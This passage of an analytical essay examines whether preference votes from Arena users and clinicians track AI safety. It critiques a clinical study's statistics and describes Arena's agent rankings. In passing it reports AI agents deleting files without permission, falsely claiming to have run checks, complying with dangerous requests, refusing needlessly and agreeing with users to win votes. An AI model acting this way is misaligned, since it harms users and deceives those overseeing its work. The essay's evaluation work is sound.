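If the labels count corrections as negative, the adjustment would instead make up for some of the votes that a model lost by correcting people. That would raise honest models in the ranking, but it would also hide that voters had penalized them for honesty.

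Adjusting directly for agreement would penalize models even when they correctly tell people they are right, because much of the agreement that voters reward is with true claims.

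## Are preferred models safer?

If voters dislike refusals and enjoy agreement, the models that win the most votes may be less safe than their rivals. *Preferred, Not Safer*, a study from August 2026, allows a direct test because it has both a preference ranking and a safety measurement for the same models. It uses 26,804 votes from MOOVE, cast by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries on clinical questions from 76 specialties.

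The clinicians didn't know which models they were comparing. Besides voting, they scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness (avoiding dangerous advice). A score of −1 or −2 counted as a failure.

The paper concludes that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety. The evidence in the published tables is more mixed, because whether preferred models appear safer depends on how an analyst counts ties, groups features and handles differences in the cases each model received.

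### Rankings and failure rates

The table lists the models from most to least preferred. The last column shows which ones clinicians also judged on images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of a heart's electrical activity.

| Model | Model coefficient | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | ECG images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
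| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
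| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

The study's main example contrasts the clinicians' favourite, gpt-oss-120b, with second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "more conservative" model whose harmlessness failure rate is 10.8 percentage points lower. The two are about 16 Elo points apart, and their confidence intervals overlap. With slightly different votes, Gemini would have ranked first, and the clinicians' favourite would have been one of the safest models in the table.

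One figure plots preference rank against harmlessness failures and reports a rank correlation of −0.64. Rank 1 is the most preferred, so a negative correlation with rank would mean that preferred models fail more often. If the team used the model coefficients instead, −0.64 would mean that preferred models fail less often, which would undercut the argument. It isn't clear from the caption whether the team used ranks or coefficients.

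Across the 12 models in the table, preference rank is almost uncorrelated with harmlessness failures (+0.06) and accuracy failures (+0.08), which matches neither reading. This is consistent with the claim that preference is a poor proxy, but gives no sign that preferred models are more dangerous. Twelve models are too few to be sure, since the 95% interval around +0.06 runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.6.

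The text and tables are inconsistent elsewhere too. The text describes 13 models, but the table lists 12. The text also says that some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, no model has a negative average for harmlessness, and only Qwen-VL Max, in ninth place, has one for accuracy.

### Harder cases for some models

All five models that clinicians judged on ECG images have higher accuracy failure rates than all seven of the others. ECGs were very hard for these models, and clinicians gave failing accuracy scores to 86.9% of the answers in that specialty. The failure rates therefore partly measure which cases a model received, as the team itself warns. (The same paper puts the five models' failure rates on ECG images between 34.8% and 53.3%. Those can't average to 86.9%, so the two tables must define failure differently or cover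 different answers.)

Overall failure rates can greatly distort a comparison when models answer different kinds of cases. In an invented example, model A answers 80 image cases and fails 40, then answers 20 text cases and fails one. Model B answers 100 text cases and fails eight. A is safer on text, the only kind of case they share, with a failure rate of 5% against 8% for B, and may well win the votes there. But A's overall failure rate is 41%, while B's is still 8%.

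If an analyst compares only the seven models without ECG cases, preference rank has a correlation of −0.21 with harmlessness failures and −0.70 with accuracy failures. The second figure would mean that preferred models make more mistakes. But the accuracy correlation shrinks to −0.20 without the two Llama models, which rank at the bottom and have no recorded accuracy failures. The interval for Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy score, 1.01 to 2.32 on a scale that stops at 2, is so wide that it suggests the model received only three to six accuracy ratings.

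The model-level evidence can therefore suggest no relationship or a fairly strong one, depending on which models the analyst includes. Comparing all the models on the same cases would be a much better test.

### When both answers are equally safe

Comparing the two answers within a vote avoids the problem of different cases, because both respond to the same prompt. The team could do this for 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total, using the scores a clinician gave to the chosen and rejected answers.

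The study emphasises that the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one in 46.0% of these votes, but it was less safe in only 4.0%. In the other 42.0%, the clinician gave both answers the same harmlessness score, so the result depends on how the analyst counts ties. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's figures.

| Criterion | Chosen answer better | Equal | Chosen answer worse | Better, equal scores dropped | Better, equal scores as half |
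|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% | 79% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% | 75% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% | 78% |

One analyst could correctly report that nearly half of the votes show no preference for safety, and another that clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time when they saw a difference in safety. The first figure matters to someone who wants to infer safety from votes alone, because many votes contain no information about it. The second is better evidence on whether clinicians give up safety for better presentation.

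Equal harmlessness scores are hard to interpret without knowing whether they are high or low. A clinician choosing between two harmless answers can pick the clearer one without sacrificing safety. Two dangerous answers are a serious problem, but choosing the other one wouldn't solve it. It is more worrying if a clinician prefers an answer that fails on harmlessness to a safe one. The chosen answer scored lower in 4.0% of the votes, so this can have happened in at most that share.

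The result also depends on how many safety criteria are counted. When the team counted every available one, the share of votes in which the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion counted fell from 46.0% to 19.8%.

The 93% is probably too high, though. The same person voted and gave the scores, so a clinician who liked an answer may have scored it generously on everything. A clinician who missed a dangerous error would have recorded no difference. Having one group of clinicians vote and another score the answers would address both problems.

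### Are clarity and completeness superficial?

The team also tested what best predicts the votes. It fitted one regression on differences in accuracy and harmlessness (the "safety signal") and another on differences in length, clarity and completeness (the "surface signal"). It compared the two regressions using a pseudo-R², which is 0 when a regression predicts no better than chance and approaches 1 as its predictions become certain and correct.

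The surface features scored 0.588 and the safety ratings 0.551, so the team concludes that surface features explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. But only length is clearly a surface feature. Clarity and completeness are clinicians' own judgements of quality, and an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The surface group also has three features to the safety group's two, which gives it a small advantage.

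The surface features and the safety ratings overlap heavily in what they predict. A regression with all the features reaches a pseudo-R² of 0.731, far below the sum of the two groups' separate figures. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.143. The remaining 0.408 is predictive power that either group alone can provide. Moving completeness into the safety group could easily reverse the surface group's lead of 0.037. Fitting length alone would show how much of the surface group's predictive power really comes from style.

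The study reports that the surface signal also leads within individual specialties. In the six groups it lists, the safety share ranges from 33.6% in urology to 45.9% in internal medicine. Across all specialties the share is 48.3%, higher than in any of the six, so it is probably also higher in the comparisons outside those groups.

A third regression, on refusals and advice to seek more urgent care, scored only 0.0002. This is consistent with the large refusal penalty on Arena, because refusals were too rare to explain much of the variation in votes, even if each one loses badly. They made up under 2% of the answers when the team split the cases by length.

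### Long answers and hard cases

Preferred models tended to be more accurate when answers were shorter, with a correlation of 0.62 between preference and accuracy, but for longer answers the correlation was 0.01. The correlation between preference and harmlessness also fell, from 0.25 for shorter answers to −0.14 for longer ones. Perhaps clinicians can judge a short answer well but miss errors in a long one.

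Case difficulty is another possible explanation. Clinicians failed about 24% of the short answers on accuracy and 50% of the long ones. They also failed more answers to long case descriptions than to short ones (39% against 24%). Complicated patients may lead models to write more and make more mistakes, in which case splitting the answers by length would partly split them into easy and hard cases.

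The drop from 0.62 to 0.01 could also be due to chance. If each correlation covers the 12 listed models, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1 to 0.9 for the first and about −0.6 to 0.6 for the second.

The text describes the association between preference and safety as negative for both short and long cases, but the table gives correlations only by answer length, and both correlations for short answers are positive. The table also reports harmlessness failure rates of at least 22% in every length group, although no model in the earlier table exceeds 18.0%. A pooled rate can't be higher than the highest rate that goes into it, so the two tables can't be reporting the same measure.

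### Reversing votes that contradict the scores

To produce a safer ranking, the team reversed a clinician's vote if the clinician had scored the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model. The team reports that this "materially changes model order", with several more conservative models rising and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones falling.

The chosen answer scored lower on harmlessness in 4.0% of the 5,168 votes and on accuracy in 2.1%, so the rule could reverse only 4.0% to 6.1% of them, or roughly 200 to 315, depending on overlap. Even so, it could easily reorder models with close scores, such as MedGemma and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are 2 Elo points apart. A changed order is therefore weak evidence of a wide gap between preference and safety.

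The rule also has an odd effect when the two criteria disagree, because it gives the win to whichever option the clinician did not choose. For example, if A is safer and B is more accurate, a clinician's choice of A becomes a win for B because of B's accuracy, and a choice of B becomes a win for A because of A's harmlessness.

An analyst could instead drop the contradictory votes, count them as ties, or reverse only those in which the chosen answer failed outright on harmlessness. Trying every rule would show whether the same models fall each time. None of these rules would change the 42.0% of votes with equal harmlessness scores, except where accuracy differed.

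### Safety and accuracy in other votes

Arena's voters usually chose the more harmful answer in the Feedback Forensics data, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were less careful than the clinicians, because harm means something different on each platform. Someone on Arena may be asking for the harmful information, while a harmful answer to a doctor is an unwanted error, such as a wrong dose.

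People come closer to sharing a standard for accuracy. When only one answer to a maths problem was right, Arena's voters chose it 74% of the time. The clinicians chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time, but that figure counts only differences in accuracy that they had noticed and scored themselves. An independent check of the answers can also catch errors that voters miss, so it gives a lower, more realistic figure.

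In July 2026, Arena began fact-checking claims from a random sample of battles because voters may not notice factual errors. It counts a claim as factual if credible online sources support it (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). Visitors to the text and search leaderboards can switch on the resulting ranking, a weighted combination of preference and factuality.

Analysts who combine preference and factuality into one score also choose how much weight to give each. Suppose model A leads model B by 20 points on preference but trails it by 30 points on factuality, on the same scale. A ranks higher overall only if factuality counts for less than 40% of the total. A combined ranking can't show how well the two scores agree, so someone who wants to know whether preferred models are more accurate needs to see the scores separately.

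### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena has also started measuring how models behave as agents that carry out tasks such as editing files or running code. Its Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions (about 3,300 per model on average) in which people gave agents real work.

The index scores failures instead of votes. The Arena changelog lists three kinds: unauthorised actions, such as an agent deleting files without permission; false attribution, meaning crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source; and "deceptive completion", such as claiming to have run checks that never took place.

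Arena lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

That differs from the order on Arena's vote-based text leaderboards in autumn 2026, where Google and Anthropic models led. But the leaderboards rank models by their chat answers, while the index covers agents' work, so the tasks differ as well as the measure. The models may also have run at different settings.

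Arena's other agent rankings cover more similar tasks, though they don't use pairwise votes either. Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall score of +20.35%, against +13.72% for GPT-6.1 Sol, in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, Opus ranked second and Sol thirteenth at their maximum settings. If Sol is one of the OpenAI models ahead of Opus on the Alignment Index, Opus has the worse record of such failures despite being the more capable agent.

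The Coding Index includes a signal that compares users' praise with their complaints. An analyst could use it to test whether people prefer better-behaved agents, by checking whether praise falls in sessions where the agent acted without permission or made a false claim. False claims that a task is finished would be especially interesting, because a user who believes one has good reason to be pleased.

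Release dates could confound such a comparison. Arena finds that alignment has improved across generations of models. If newer models also win more votes, preference and alignment will be correlated across the 27 models even if users pay no attention to alignment. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would reduce this problem.

Behavioural scores depend on analyst choices too. In October 2026, Arena changed how it scores agents' use of the command line, and many models' results changed. An AI judge replaced simple rules for spotting failures, and the score now measures failures per command instead of the time taken to recover from a failure. Arena updated its agent signal definitions again on 18 November, so later scores may not match those from the launch of the Alignment Index.

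### Which kind of safety?

A model can be careful with a user's files and still help that user commit fraud. Arena's first agent safety ranking, released on 3 December 2026, measures whether models help with dangerous requests. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), reports that Arena took 735 such requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 models with downloadable weights. The models worked as agents in a sandbox with no internet access, and other AI models judged whether they had helped.

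On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Over five attempts at each request, the averages rise to 28.8% for all models and 68.3% for MiniMax's. The increase presumably comes from counting a request as a failure if any of the five runs complied, since nobody pressed the agents with follow-up questions. The choice of measure matters because a determined criminal can try again.

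A safety ranking based only on how often models comply with harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. A model that voters dislike for needless refusals could do well on Arena's safety ranking and poorly on this index. The relationship between preference and safety could therefore be positive or negative, depending on the measure.

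The choice may matter less if good behaviours tend to occur together. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. It found a general alignment factor, meaning that models which did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. Clinical mistakes may not follow this pattern, because a model that does well on these behaviours can still misread an ECG.

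Arena's safety ranking doesn't yet include GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which hold many of the top places in its vote-based rankings. Arena plans to test closed models with the same method, which would let readers compare votes and compliance among the models people prefer most.
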